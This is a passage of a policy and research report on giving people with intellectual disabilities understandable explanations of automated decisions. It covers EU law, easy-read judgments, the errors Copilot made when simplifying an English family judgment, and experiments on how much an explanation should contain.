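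The reasons for the delay support this reading. The European Union justified it mainly on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time, but an organisation has little need for a technical standard to tell someone why it refused them a benefit.

Article 86 may not apply yet, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in the postponed part of the Act. A transitional rule also limits its reach. For high-risk systems already in use before the postponed part begins to apply, the Act applies only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Read literally, this rule would exempt every such system in use today, at least for now, and a lender that never changed its model might never owe an explanation under Article 86.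 But the preamble discusses the rule as a grace period for product requirements, so a court might not extend it to a personal right.

The dispute may have little practical effect before December 2027. The duty to tell people that a high-risk system helped to decide their case is also postponed, and Wendehorst and Dorffner observe that this notice is often how people learn that AI was involved. Until then, the GDPR is the safer basis for a request.

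### Whether B2 is low enough

Since 28 June 2025, the Accessibility Act has required banks to make their information for consumers understandable, at a level of complexity no higher than B2. This is the fourth of six levels in the Common European Framework of Reference for Languages, which the Council of Europe designed to describe foreign-language learners' ability. A reader at B2 can follow the main ideas of a complex text, even on abstract subjects. A reader at A2, two levels lower, can manage short texts about familiar matters in common words. Producers of easy texts in Austria and Germany usually aim between A1 and B1.

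B2 is therefore too high for most easy-read users. A bank could probably write, "We declined your application because your outstanding balance is high in relation to your credit limit," without exceeding B2. For easy-read users, it could instead write, "We said no to your loan. You owe €4,800 on your credit card. The most you can owe is €5,000. That is too close." This version also gives the figures an applicant would need for an appeal.

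The scale is an imperfect guide. A learner at A2 may have a law degree and an excellent memory, while someone with an intellectual disability may know every word of a letter in their own language and still lose track of how three conditions combine. Simpler vocabulary and grammar would not solve that problem.

Reasonable arguments support B2. It is a ceiling, so banks can write more simply, and one rule for every customer is easier to enforce than a duty to adapt each letter. Credit agreements contain conditions that other laws require, and a bank under pressure to reach A2 might leave some of them out. The Act can also be read as requiring both that the information be understandable and that it not exceed B2. On that reading, a B2 text that disabled customers could not understand would still break the law, though a bank would reply that the ceiling defines what "understandable" means.

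The ceiling may not cover refusals. The Act applies to banking services provided to consumers, and a refused applicant has arguably not received one. An applicant could answer that assessing the application is part of the service. The ceiling would not have helped CK either way, because it doesn't cover phone companies or firms that only calculate scores. It also doesn't cover disability budgets.

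### Whether a person can demand easy read

None of the four laws expressly entitles anyone to an easy-read explanation of an individual decision. The best argument for such a right starts from the GDPR. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court of Justice of the European Union wrote that the person must be able "fully to understand" the information and use it to contest the decision, and Joan can do neither if she cannot read the explanation. The GDPR's preamble also mentions visual aids where appropriate, which could include the pictures in easy read.

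The argument against is that Article 12 requires "clear and plain language", which sounds like one standard for everyone. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, information is intelligible if an average member of its intended audience can understand it. EU lawmakers also set a specific level for banks, so they could have set one here. And lenders often don't know that an applicant has a cognitive disability, because the GDPR discourages them from collecting such sensitive information.

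These objections are much weaker against a disability agency, which already knows about the disability and whose average audience member is disabled. If it runs a programme for people with intellectual disabilities, even the average-reader test seems to require something close to easy read. Under the same guidelines, organisations should take account of disabled people's needs when they know that disabled people use their services. A bank whose customer has asked for easy read falls somewhere in between, and the Court of Justice has not settled what the bank owes.

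The UN convention strengthens the case without deciding it. Its definition of communication includes plain language, but its wording is cautious on the points that matter here:

- Article 9 requires governments to make information accessible and to promote assistance for disabled people who need it. It mentions "easy to read" forms only for signs in public buildings.
- Article 13 requires effective access to justice, with adjustments to procedures, including at "preliminary stages" of legal proceedings. A letter that starts the time limit for an appeal might count as such a stage. A bank's refusal probably would not.
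- Article 21 requires governments to provide accessible versions of information for the general public, which a personal decision is not. It also requires them to facilitate accessible communication in "official interactions", which could include one. Private companies need only be "urged" to follow.

The Court of Justice held in 2014 that the convention's provisions are not precise and unconditional enough for people to rely on them directly in EU law. Judges must still interpret EU law consistently with the convention as far as possible. A claimant would therefore have to argue that "intelligible" in the GDPR means intelligible to that particular person, and cite the convention in support.

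National law can be far more specific. Under section 11 of Germany's Disability Equality Act, in the version that took effect in 2018, federal authorities should explain official decisions simply to people with intellectual disabilities who ask. If that is not enough, they should use *Leichte Sprache*, the German form of easy read. This comes closest to the right in question, although "should" leaves room for exceptions and the rule does not bind private lenders. The easy text explains the official decision but does not replace it. If the person who simplified it changed a reason by mistake, the reader could spend an appeal disputing a reason the authority never relied on.

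## Easy read written by people and by machines

Germany's rule rests on the assumption that people with intellectual disabilities understand an official decision better in easy read. Researchers have tested easy read on these readers mostly with health leaflets, and have found much less evidence of a benefit than its wide use would suggest. *Easy read and accessible information for people with intellectual disabilities* (Chinn and Homeyard, 2016) reviewed 42 papers published before December 2015 and found only limited support for the idea that easy read helps people take part in their own health care. A later review, *Easy Read Health Information for People With Intellectual Disabilities* (Wilson, Irvine and colleagues, 2026), found 29 studies from 2006 to 2024, 26 of them conducted in the UK. Most of the studies included 20 or fewer people with intellectual disabilities, and the median was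 seven.

Participants generally liked easy read, and many felt they had understood more. Only four of the 29 studies were experiments that measured what people learned, and their results conflict. In one, participants' knowledge improved significantly and stayed higher for six months, but they had helpers during and after the sessions, so the text's contribution is unclear. In a pilot study, everyone answered every question correctly with help, but the researchers had not tested what they knew beforehand. In a set of single-case experiments, people gave more correct answers when they used the text alone, and still more when someone supported them. The fourth study, a randomised trial, found no significant benefit.

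### A trial of simpler wording and scripted help

In *An open randomised controlled trial of the effects of linguistic simplification*, Buell and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 60 adults with intellectual disabilities in the east of England to four groups of 15. Each person read about 280 words on food and health, in either simple or complex wording, and could ask for help reading individual words. In two of the groups, a helper also went through the text with the reader, following a script that consisted of a summary, an explanation of each page, a sample question and an example of what might follow from the advice.

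Each participant then answered eight questions, worth 28 points in total. The first asked which foods give you energy. The last asked what someone with a broken arm should eat, which the reader had to infer. The average scores were:

| Wording | With scripted help | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 16.8 | 14.1 |
| Complex | 12.9 | 14.7 |

Simple wording raised the average by about 1.7 points and help raised it by about 0.4, but neither difference was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for simple wording ran from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 4.3, so the trial is consistent with either no benefit or a useful one. Buell and colleagues had planned for a very large effect, and 60 people were too few to reliably detect a modest one.

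The complex text also looked like easy read. Buell and colleagues modelled both texts on real easy read documents from England's Department of Health and gave them the same layout and, as far as possible, the same pictures. According to a readability formula, the department's documents ranged from suitable for children of eight or nine to suitable for university students. The trial cannot show whether easy read works better than an ordinary letter, because no participant read one. Even the simple text was probably too hard for many participants, whose average reading comprehension was that of a seven-year-old.

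Participants' language ability mattered far more than either change. Their scores on a vocabulary test accounted for 47% of the variation in their answers. After Buell and colleagues controlled for vocabulary, people with a helper did significantly better on the simple text than on the complex one, perhaps because a spoken explanation on top of a difficult text gave them more to process. But this result is fragile, because it disappeared when they controlled for reading comprehension instead.

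### Helpers, connecting words and pictures

The helpers in the trial gave everyone the same explanation, and most participants listened passively. A relative or support worker can connect a letter with events the reader remembers, and can ring the agency. The trial is therefore weak evidence against the kind of help Judge Winmill ordered for appeals in Idaho. In 16 of the studies Wilson and colleagues reviewed, people with intellectual disabilities seemed to value having a support person, and in three they thought easy read was not enough without one.

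However, helpers can make things worse. One researcher in the review found that they could slant the message or give unrequested advice. In the single-case experiments, a spoken explanation lowered comprehension in 17% of cases. Relying on one helper also burdens that person. *How do Australian mental health services use easy read* describes a mother who often went to appointments in her son's place and felt the strain of being the only person who passed health information on to him. Some staff worried that depending on families could hide the services' own failings.

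Buell and colleagues describe two experiments by Fajardo and colleagues on how wording affects comprehension in people with intellectual disabilities. In the 2013 experiment, familiar connecting words such as "because" and "so" helped readers draw inferences, while more common vocabulary made no significant difference. In the 2014 experiment, readers understood less when a text repeated its nouns and verbs, although the Department of Health's guidelines recommended repetition. The result on connecting words is especially relevant to explanations of decisions. A writer might split "You get fewer hours because we think you live with your sister" into two short sentences. Each would be easier to read, but the split would remove "because", which tells the reader that the second sentence is the reason for the first.

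Pictures are the most recognisable feature of easy read, but there is little evidence that they improve understanding. How they are arranged may matter more than whether they are included. Sieghart and colleagues asked 43 easy-read users to match plays with dates on a theatre's mobile site. The share who managed without help was 53% with a text list, 45% when small pictures were added to the list, and 79% when the site also had a row of large pictures with the titles printed on them. Some people mistook the venue for the play in the first two layouts, but nobody did in the third.

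Participants read dates written in digits quickly and confidently. This is encouraging for letters that give a deadline, although finding a date on a programme is easier than working out which of two dates is the deadline.

Sieghart and colleagues also asked people to order tickets, a task a little closer to making an appeal because it takes several steps. All 43 managed to use the ticket button, but only 49% filled in their contact details without help on the first attempt. On the second attempt, with a progress bar, 81% did. Some participants finished very fast but said they would never do this in real life because they were not allowed to order. Someone could likewise understand an entire appeal form and still not send it, because a parent or guardian handles such things.

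### Changes in how a text treats its reader

A reader can also fully understand an easy text but be left with a poorer idea of what they are entitled to do. In 2024, researchers compared five health documents with their easy read versions. They looked beyond difficulty at how each text portrayed people with intellectual disabilities, how the writer addressed the reader, and how the text was organised. The easy versions often used less empowering and less inclusive language.

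The same could easily happen to a decision letter. Suppose the original reads, "You may challenge this decision, and you may choose someone to help you," and the easy version reads, "Do not worry about this letter. Your carer will talk to you." The second is kind and simple, but it removes both of the reader's choices. A comprehension quiz on the easy version would not reveal the loss.

In some of the studies reviewed by Wilson and colleagues, researchers judged easy read material unsuitable because it was inaccurate, left out information, or pressed the reader to comply, as well as because the language was too hard. An agency that would rather not receive appeals has a motive to bias its explanations in the same way.

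Producers' checks varied widely. Some texts went through as many as six drafts and 21 reviewers, while the organisers of one project approved theirs without revisions. People with intellectual disabilities helped to write or review the material in 13 studies, and health professionals with expertise in the subject reviewed it in only nine. Readers with intellectual disabilities can point out confusing sentences and pictures, but only somebody who knows how a decision was made can tell when a clear sentence gives the wrong reason for it.

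### Judgments in easy read

Courts have an advantage here, because the judge who made the decision can write or check the easy version. Mexico's Supreme Court issued its first easy read judgment on 16 October 2013, according to Senadores Ciudadanos, a group in the Mexican Senate. According to *Reseña del Amparo en Revisión 159/2013* (Arzate Alemán, 2019), it was for Ricardo Adair, who has Asperger's syndrome and whose neurological development was harmed by a lack of oxygen at birth. He had challenged the rules of *interdicción*, which allowed a court to restrict an adult's legal capacity.

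Adair had asked for an easy version in his petition. According to a document from the Senado de la República, the judges put one before the traditional text, in ten statements. They began by telling him that he was right, then explained that another judge would soon call him to ask for his opinion about his disability and would talk with him several times.

The Supreme Court also drew from the case the general criterion that a judge who hears a case about a person with an intellectual disability must issue a complementary judgment in easy read (Senado de la República). The Court published this as an isolated criterion, which guides other Mexican courts without binding them. The easy version should suit the person's particular disability and does not replace the traditional judgment (Senado de la República). If the two differ, the traditional text would presumably prevail, so the reader of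 the easy version bears the risk of a mistake in it, as in Germany.

The high court of the Mexican state of Tabasco passed on the Supreme Court's advice to its judges (TSJ Tabasco, 2021). The advice was to use everyday words and short paragraphs, avoid technical terms, and address the text as far as possible to the person concerned, explaining what that person asked for and what the court decided. A judgment is easier to tailor in this way than a leaflet because it concerns one person's case.

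Judges followed the advice with mixed results. For *Guía para elaborar sentencias en formato de lectura fácil*, a guide published by Mexico's Supreme Court, Suárez de los Santos, Sánchez Rivera and colleagues (2022) reviewed 47 easy read judgments and other rulings from Mexico's federal courts and 19 from Spain, Peru and Argentina. The weaknesses included missing identifying details, unclear structure and text that was still inaccessible. They also consulted 41 judges and court staff in seven groups, and people with intellectual disabilities checked that the guide was accessible. The guide divides the work of producing an easy version into planning, drafting and review, and advises courts not to leave anything for the reader to infer.

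The Supreme Court (Suprema Corte de Justicia de la Nación, 2024) has also published an easy read book about judgments, with a chapter on what to do if you disagree with one. A general book like this is useful for any reader, but it cannot give the deadline in a person's own case, so the easy version of the judgment has to include it.

Some judges in England have written the judgment itself in simple language, so no reasons can be lost between a full version and an easy one. The Transparency Project, a charity that explains the family courts, lists several examples. In 2016 Mr Justice Peter Jackson wrote one for a mother with learning difficulties and her children. In 2018 Deputy District Judge Reed wrote another so that a father with learning difficulties could understand it and have a record of what had happened. But this approach requires a judge with the time and skill, and it may not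 work for complicated law.

### How language models write easy read

Language models write much faster than judges. Developers get them to write easy read mainly by giving them instructions, known as a prompt, or by training them further on examples.

Ayesh, Gutiérrez-Rolón and Alva-Manchego (2025), in *CardiffNLP at CLEARS-2025*, used prompts in a competition to simplify Spanish texts. The organisers supplied 3,000 local news items from the province of Alicante, each with a plain-language version and an easy read version for comparison. The final prompt included:

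- an instruction to read the text first and then simplify it sentence by sentence
- rules from Spanish and European guidelines for easy read
- three simplified texts as examples
- a fixed format for the answer, so that a program could extract it

Without examples, the first model Ayesh and colleagues tried got dates wrong and changed "2000 people" to "many people". They counted the changed number as a factual error, although Inclusion Europe advises human writers to do much the same. Such a change does little harm in a report on a village festival, but in a letter about a debt, "You owe a lot of money" would leave the reader with no figure to check.

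Ayesh and colleagues describe an earlier Spanish project whose developers trained a model using a set of 1,941 sentence pairs, each with an original and an easy read version. A model ten times larger did better without this training when the developers had it translate the text into English, simplify it and translate it back, although each translation could also change the meaning.

Developers can also train a model on people's preferences. They show someone two versions of a text, ask which is better, and adjust the model to produce more text like the preferred version. According to Moreno and Martínez (2026), in *A Human-in/on-the-Loop Framework for Accessible Text Generation*, Gao and colleagues did this in 2025 with feedback from experts and 15 people with intellectual disabilities. They judged it effective for adapting texts to individual readers. Preferences are a good guide to style,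 but someone who doesn't understand the original letter cannot know which of two simplified versions has the right deadline.

### Automatic scores and tests on readers

In the Spanish competition, Ayesh and colleagues came second for easy read, with a score of 71% against the winner's 72%. The score averaged two measures of how similar each text was to the version in the organisers' collection. One compared the words in the two texts and gave more weight to rare words. The other used a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and compared the lists. A separate formula measured how easy the text was to read, and no people with intellectual disabilities read the results.

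These scores can miss a serious mistake. For example, a model might swap the dates in "Your payment stops on 1 March unless we get your form by 14 February" and write "Your payment stops on 14 February unless we get your form by 1 March." The two sentences contain the same words, so a calculation that only counts words treats them as identical. They are also the same length, so a readability formula gives them the same score. The other calculation might show a slight difference, but only a slight one, because both sentences are about a payment, a form and two dates.

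An unfaithful text can still get a high readability score. In an early test, the output of the prompt that led to wrong dates scored 93 for ease of reading, compared with 81 for the simplified versions in the organisers' collection. Its similarity score was low, which shows why developers use both kinds of measure. Ayesh and colleagues worked with small models, and today's best models probably make fewer obvious mistakes of this kind. Their remaining mistakes may be subtler and even harder to detect with a similarity score.

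Tests on readers are rarer, and so far most have measured something narrower than understanding of a whole text. Moreno and Martínez report experiments in which 25 people with intellectual disabilities and 25 older adults marked difficult words and judged whether suggested synonyms fitted the context. The people with intellectual disabilities rejected every suggestion in 7.6% of cases, compared with 16.6% for the older adults. Moreno and Martínez think people with intellectual disabilities may be more flexible. They might also be more likely to miss a wrong synonym, which would be a reason not to leave the checking to readers alone.

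Agencies also can't assume that people will use a chatbot to simplify the letters they receive. Sieghart and colleagues found that about half of their control group of university students and professors used ChatGPT, but none of the easy-read users did. They also cite a review of 104 articles on applications of language models, which found no studies involving people with intellectual disabilities.

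Moreno and Martínez propose a system in which people guide the model while it writes and experts review the results. Automatic rules would trigger an expert review when a particular problem occurred. An agency could, for instance, require a person to check any letter that had lost a date, an amount or the word "unless". This would take little effort and catch many mistakes, but it would miss the swapped dates, because both dates are still there.

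### Insertion, deletion and substitution

A simplified text can differ from the original because the writer or model has added something (insertion), left something out (deletion) or replaced something (substitution). The sentence about the payment shows how each can harm the reader:

| Simplified version | Change | What could happen |
|---|---|---|
| "Your payment stops on 1 March unless we get your form by 14 February. You can email it." | Insertion | The reader emails the form to an agency that accepts only paper |
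| "Your payment stops on 1 March." | Deletion | The reader thinks nothing can be done |
| "Please send us your form by 14 February." | Deletion | The reader doesn't realise that the payment depends on it |
| "Your payment stops on 14 February unless we get your form by 1 March." | Substitution | The reader sends the form on 20 February, too late |
| "Your payment stops on 1 March unless you send your form by 14 February." | Substitution | The reader posts the form on 13 February and it arrives on the 16th |

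The change in the last version is the easiest to overlook. A good editor might well prefer "you send" to "we get" because it is more direct and puts the reader in charge. Most readers would never notice the difference, and some would lose their payment because of it.

Insertions can also be promises. The original only warns what will happen if the form is late. Rewording it positively as "Send your form by 14 February and you will keep your payment" adds a promise, because the agency might receive the form on time and still stop the payment after reading the answers.

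Many guidelines recommend positive sentences because negative ones are harder to understand. Sentences with "unless" are difficult to make positive because "unless" means "if not". "If your form comes after 14 February, your payment will stop on 1 March" is simple and positive, but it doesn't cover someone who never sends the form. A safer version uses one negative: "We must have your form by 14 February. If we do not have it by then, your payment will stop on 1 March."

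Easy read writers have to delete things, and explaining a difficult word is an insertion, so not every deletion or insertion is an error. A practical test is whether the change could lead the reader to do something different. Dropping the agency's reference number from the explanation is harmless if the number is at the top of the letter, but dropping "by 14 February" could cause the reader to miss a deadline.

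### A judgment simplified by Copilot

In May 2026, an English family court judgment, *Re B* (Hesford, 2026), included two simplified versions that Microsoft's Copilot had produced from the full text. One is a simple story and the other is a list of bullet points with emoji. The Transparency Project thought this might be a first.

The case concerned a little girl, B, who had suffered a serious skull fracture as a baby. Both parents have learning difficulties. The mother's reading comprehension is that of a child of about 11, and the father's that of a child of seven and a half to eight. Specialists called intermediaries helped them communicate in court and would use the simplified versions when discussing the judgment with them.

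Judge Hesford wrote that all the advocates found the versions "immensely useful". In the introductory note, she mentioned the prompts but not how anyone had checked the results. She also did not say which text prevails if a simplified version differs from the full judgment, though the simplified versions are clearly summaries of it.

Copilot got the central findings right. B suffered serious harm, one of her parents caused it, the judge could not tell which one, and nobody had proved it was deliberate. However, Copilot changed several other things.

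One difference is the reason given for a finding. Hesford found that a parent had caused the injuries while handling B with less than reasonable care. According to the simple story, however, the care fell short because nobody "properly recognised or dealt with" a serious event. Hesford did call the delay in getting medical help inappropriate, but she declined to find that either parent had failed to protect B. A parent who relied on the story could prepare to answer the wrong accusation.

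Another change makes the parents look worse. The council had accused them of domestic abuse, but Hesford rejected this, writing that there was "simply no evidence" for it. In the story this became "not enough evidence to prove serious domestic abuse", and in the bullet points the judge did not find "strong proof". Both phrases suggest that there was some evidence, or some milder abuse. Such small substitutions would hardly change a similarity score.

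Both simplified versions also state that B has contact with her parents. In the full judgment, the father's contact is currently suspended. He would know about the suspension, but he might reasonably wonder whether the judge had changed it.

The omissions in the story are more serious. The council planned for B to be adopted and to have no direct contact with her parents afterwards. The story never mentions adoption, and says instead that B might return to her parents or live "somewhere else". It also leaves out the judge's criticism of the council, including a court order that attributed a delay to "repeated litigation failures". Her criticism covered inadequate inquiries about relatives who might care for B and a three-month delay in arranging advocacy services for the parents. The parents could raise these points at the next hearing, where the judge would decide B's future.

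The parents had been in court, and their lawyers and intermediaries could fill these gaps. Someone who receives a benefit decision by post may have had no hearing and no such help. The Transparency Project welcomed the simplified versions but said that a human needs to check them, and that it is better for the judge to do this than for a reader or reporter to make their own version. The comparison with the full judgment supports that advice, because a judge reading the story beside the full text could have corrected most of these points in a few minutes.

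### When the original is wrong

The check works for a judgment because the full text contains the judge's own reasons. But a letter about an automated decision only reports what a formula or model produced, and the writer of the letter may have misunderstood the calculation or never seen it.

Suppose Joan's agency had first written an ordinary letter: "Owing to financial constraints, your weekly allocation has been reduced to 15 hours." A language model turns this into "We have less money this year. You will get 15 hours each week." This preserves the meaning almost perfectly, and an editor would find no insertions, deletions or substitutions. Joan would understand every word, but the reason would still be false, because the formula doesn't use the agency's funds as an input.

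Comparing an easy version with its source can only show whether the two texts agree. A faithful simplification describes the system as accurately as its source does, so it repeats any mistakes in the source and may spread them to people who could not read the original.

The comparison can even penalise the better explanation. If an editor looked up Joan's record and wrote, "You get fewer hours because you can cook now and we think you live with your sister," the explanation would be faithful to the formula but have little in common with the letter about financial constraints. Someone comparing the two texts would mark it as a substitution, and an automatic similarity score would fall. A developer who trained a model to raise that score would teach it to keep the false reason.

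The same applies to the payment. If the agency's computer actually stops payments when a form arrives after 7 February, "We must have your form by 14 February" misleads the reader even though it matches the letter. Wording the "unless" carefully would not help, and somebody would have to look at the rule in the program.

Searching a text for contradictions does not solve this either. Sir Colin Birss, a senior English judge, asks Copilot to find inconsistencies in his judgments before he issues them, and calls it "remarkably effective", according to The Transparency Project. Such a check could be useful before a judgment is simplified. In *Re B*, Hesford wrote in one paragraph that she was satisfied the injuries were not deliberate, and in another that she was not satisfied they were deliberate. These are different findings, and Copilot's story kept only the second. But the letter about financial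 constraints contains no contradiction, so the same search would not flag it.

An agency therefore needs to check the easy version against the calculation as well as the letter. For Joan, the reviewer would need the formula and both years' entries. Even then, the reviewer could not tell that the entry about her sister was a mistake, though Joan would know at once if the entry was in her letter.

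## Experiments on how much an explanation should tell

Joan can correct the entry about her sister only if the agency includes it in her letter, but each entry makes the letter longer and harder to read. Computer scientists face the same trade-off when they explain a complex model, and one popular method expresses the trade-off as a sum that a program minimises. Other researchers have run experiments with people to test how much an explanation should contain. None of the experiments described here set out to recruit people with intellectual disabilities.

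### The trade-off as a formula

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, the common alternative to SHAP. They argued that nobody can follow an explanation with hundreds of factors, even if every number in it is right. LIME therefore explains one output with a much simpler model that imitates the real one for similar cases. It makes many altered copies of the case, runs them through the real model, and looks for a simple model that gives nearly the same results:

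ξ(x) = the g that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here x is the case, f is the real model, g is a candidate simple model, and ξ(x) is the explanation that LIME chooses. Ω is the complexity of g, such as the number of factors in it. L is the mismatch between g and f near the case:

L = Σ πₓ(z) [f(z) − g(z)]²

For each nearby case z, the program squares the difference between the two models' outputs and multiplies it by a weight, πₓ(z), which is larger for cases that more closely resemble x. It then adds up the results.

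Suppose Joan's agency chose in this way between its full formula and a shorter version. LIME would generate artificial cases, but ten real clients with equal weights keep the arithmetic short. According to the agency's records, nine of them live with relatives and one lives alone. Let Ω be 30 points for each factor, an arbitrary charge. The explanation with the lower total wins:

| Explanation | Mismatch (L) | Complexity (Ω) | Total |
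|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours, plus 3 per task, plus 5 if you live alone | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 6 hours, plus 3 per task | 25 | 30 | 55 |

Under this formula, the shorter explanation is better. It is exactly right for nine clients and 5 hours too low for the one who lives alone, so the mismatch is 5² = 25. Raising the 6 to 6.5 would cut the mismatch to 22.5, but the explanation would then be slightly wrong for the other nine too. If five of the ten lived alone, the mismatch would be 125, and the longer explanation would be clearly better under the same formula. The chosen explanation omits living alone only because few of the clients live alone.

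Joan's record places her among the nine. The short explanation gives 6 + 9 = 15 hours, which is what she received, so her case adds nothing to the mismatch. But she really lives alone, and the explanation omits the factor she could have used. Like the measures of faithfulness for credit notices, the mismatch can't show that a record is wrong.

In their experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues set a limit, K, on how many factors an explanation could contain, instead of penalizing each one. With a limit of one, the program would have to drop a factor from the agency's formula no matter how many clients lived alone. They suggested that K could be as large as the user can handle, but they used a fixed number and left the question of how large it should be to later research. They also warned that if a model behaves irregularly even among very similar cases, there may be no faithful simple explanation.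 The program can estimate the mismatch and report it to the user, which might help an engineer, but Joan could do nothing with the number 25.

### Soundness and completeness in a music recommender

The best-known experiment on how much an explanation should tell predates LIME. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) questioned the common practice of explaining a recommendation in a single sentence. They built a song recommender and separately varied the soundness and completeness of its explanations.

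The system first found people with similar taste among about 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm and picked artists those people liked. It then chose songs with 100 decision trees, each a series of questions about things like a song's loudness and tempo. Seventeen participants listened to up to eight recommended songs, with explanations on paper, and said after each one why they thought the system had chosen it. Kulesza and colleagues divided them at random into four groups:

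| Soundness | Completeness | Reason for each song | Other information |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Some of the 100 trees | 15 similar listeners, the system's confidence, a flow chart of the whole process |
| Medium | Medium | One tree that imitated the 100 | 10 similar listeners, the system's confidence |
| High | Low | Some of the 100 trees | 5 similar listeners |
| Low | High | A tree with a single question | 15 similar listeners, the system's confidence, the flow chart |

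Everyone also received a list of the song facts the system could use. Kulesza and colleagues scored each person's understanding from 0 to 10, based on the number of correct statements minus the number of incorrect ones.

Three of the four highest scores came from the group with the fullest explanations, and most of the medium group scored near the bottom, although the researchers had expected the medium explanations to work best and the fullest ones to overwhelm people. Completeness seemed to matter more than soundness. People with highly complete explanations named an average of 5.5 facts that the system used, compared with 4.3 for the others, and made fewer wrong guesses. Highly sound explanations made people more uncertain, and these people expressed doubts or asked for more detail about twice as often as the others. People given explanations with high soundness but low completeness had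 some of the worst scores, perhaps because the complicated trees took up all their attention.

The group that received explanations with low soundness and high completeness thought they were well worth the effort but trusted them least. One participant couldn't understand why loudness kept coming up as the reason. Kulesza and colleagues nevertheless advised designers to sacrifice soundness before completeness when users won't bother with a full explanation.

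That is poor advice for a decision letter. A false reason for recommending a song does the listener almost no harm, but a false reason for a budget cut can make someone lose a year's support. The participants also saw the same reason for song after song, which could make them suspicious. Joan gets one letter a year, so she would have no such pattern to notice.

The finding about completeness is more useful, but there is very little evidence for it. Each group had four or five people, aged 19 to 34, recruited through flyers and university mailing lists. They had up to two hours, with a researcher present. The average participant in Buell's easy read trial read at the level of a seven-year-old. Someone reading at that level might get nothing from a flow chart and be put off the rest. No group received just one or two true reasons in simple words, so the experiment can't show whether such an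 explanation is better or worse than a full one.

One result that may well carry over is that every participant at some point assumed the system used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though all of them had the full list. People evidently fill gaps in an explanation with guesses. A reader who finds the list harder to use would presumably guess more.

### Longer rules and false confidence

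Later experiments recruited more people and gave them narrower tasks. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) paid 600 online workers to check recommendations for imaginary aliens. Each worker saw facts about an alien, a set of rules and a recommended meal or medicine, then decided whether the recommendation followed from the rules. Using aliens kept workers from relying on what they already knew about food or illness.

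Each extra line of rules added three to four seconds to the average answer time and made workers like the explanation less. Accuracy fell only slightly as the rules grew longer, most clearly in the medical version. Workers could apparently cope with longer explanations by taking more time.

In Narayanan and colleagues' experiments, some rules defined a new term on a separate line, such as "windy" for checking the news or coughing, while others wrote "checking the news or coughing" wherever it was needed. The researchers expected the separate definition to help, but people were 12 to 15 seconds faster without it and preferred the longer line. This supports Inclusion Europe's advice for easy read to explain a difficult word where it appears. It fits less well with the advice to put one idea in each sentence, because readers then have to connect the sentences themselves.

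But these participants could manage a long line. About two thirds had a degree, and Narayanan and colleagues excluded anyone who failed the practice questions, which reduced the sample from 600 to 452. They did this mainly to remove people who were rushing for the money, but it would also have removed anyone who found the task too hard. An agency therefore can't assume that the effect on accuracy would also be small for readers with intellectual disabilities. An extra line might cause them to answer wrongly rather than just more slowly.

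People can also feel that they understand an explanation when they don't. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. People think they know how a bicycle works, for example, until they have to explain it. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for this illusion in readers of SHAP explanations. Participants played private lenders and saw 16 loan requests, each with a model's estimate of the risk of default. Colours showed which facts had raised or lowered the estimate. Participants rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7 at several points, then predicted its estimates for new requests.

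In the larger of two studies, with 107 online workers, the average rating rose from 4.33 to 4.75 after people saw an explanation. They then answered an average of 2.66 of the eight test questions correctly, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. After they saw their results, the average rating fell to 3.64, below its starting point. The 40 people in the other study, which had a moderator, did only slightly better, with an average of 2.85 correct answers. Many of them had already lowered their rating when they had to describe the model in writing.

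All the online workers had degrees, and the other participants came from a university mailing list. If such people overrate their understanding, asking readers whether an easy read letter was clear would be a poor way to judge it. But the size of the effect could be quite different in people with intellectual disabilities. Some may be less confident because people have often told them they misunderstood, while others may say yes to please the person asking. Writing a description of 50 to 100 words would also be an unfair test for many of them, so an interviewer could instead ask, "What would you tell the agency if this was wrong?"

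### Studies from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies have looked at differences between readers. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 people online to accept or reject eight loan applications. Some had no help. The rest saw an AI model's prediction, either without an explanation or with one of four kinds: similar past applications, feature attribution, an if-then rule, or counterfactuals. The model's prediction was wrong in three of the eight cases.

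Cau and Spano's planned test found no clear advantage for feature attribution. In an unplanned analysis, counterfactuals seemed to make people's decisions more accurate overall, though less so when the AI was right. Yet people rated counterfactuals as harder to understand than feature attribution. If the result holds up, people do not always decide best with the explanation they find easiest to understand.

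The "cognitive capabilities" in the title refer to Need for Cognition, which is how much someone enjoys thinking hard. This has little to do with disability, since someone with an intellectual disability may also enjoy thinking hard. Cau and Spano measured it with a six-item questionnaire, divided people into a high and a low group, and found no significant difference in accuracy or in how hard the task felt. The study required good English and excluded anyone who failed one of five attention checks, so it probably included few people who struggle to read or concentrate. Its participants were also deciding about other people's loans, not looking for a mistake in their own records.

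In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) compared how people reason with ordinary feature attribution, which shows the facts for and against an output, and with a simpler display of only the facts in its favour. In interviews with 20 students, everyone who saw both sides used roughly the same method, adding up the bars on each side and choosing the larger total. With the simpler display, people reasoned in several ways, some of them mistaken, and one student gave up on the explanation. Another decided that a wine was of a certain type whenever its "vinegar taint" had a longer bar than its alcohol, regardless of how much of either it contained.

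Bin Rawshan and colleagues then tested 335 people online. Those who saw both sides predicted the model's outputs significantly better than those who saw no explanation, and marginally better than those who saw only one side. Showing only one side made the display simpler but harder to reason with. This raises a concern about credit notices in the United States, which list only the reasons against an applicant, although applicants don't normally have to predict a model's outputs.

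Bin Rawshan and colleagues also used a computer model of their participants to simulate the effect of showing more facts. Accuracy rose with the number of facts, provided the display showed both sides. But the simulated people had the memory and habits of the real participants, and the researchers had excluded 165 others who failed a comprehension check, so the simulation can't show how many facts a person with a poor memory could use. The researchers acknowledge that their model underrepresents marginalised groups and propose adding those groups' ways of reasoning to it.

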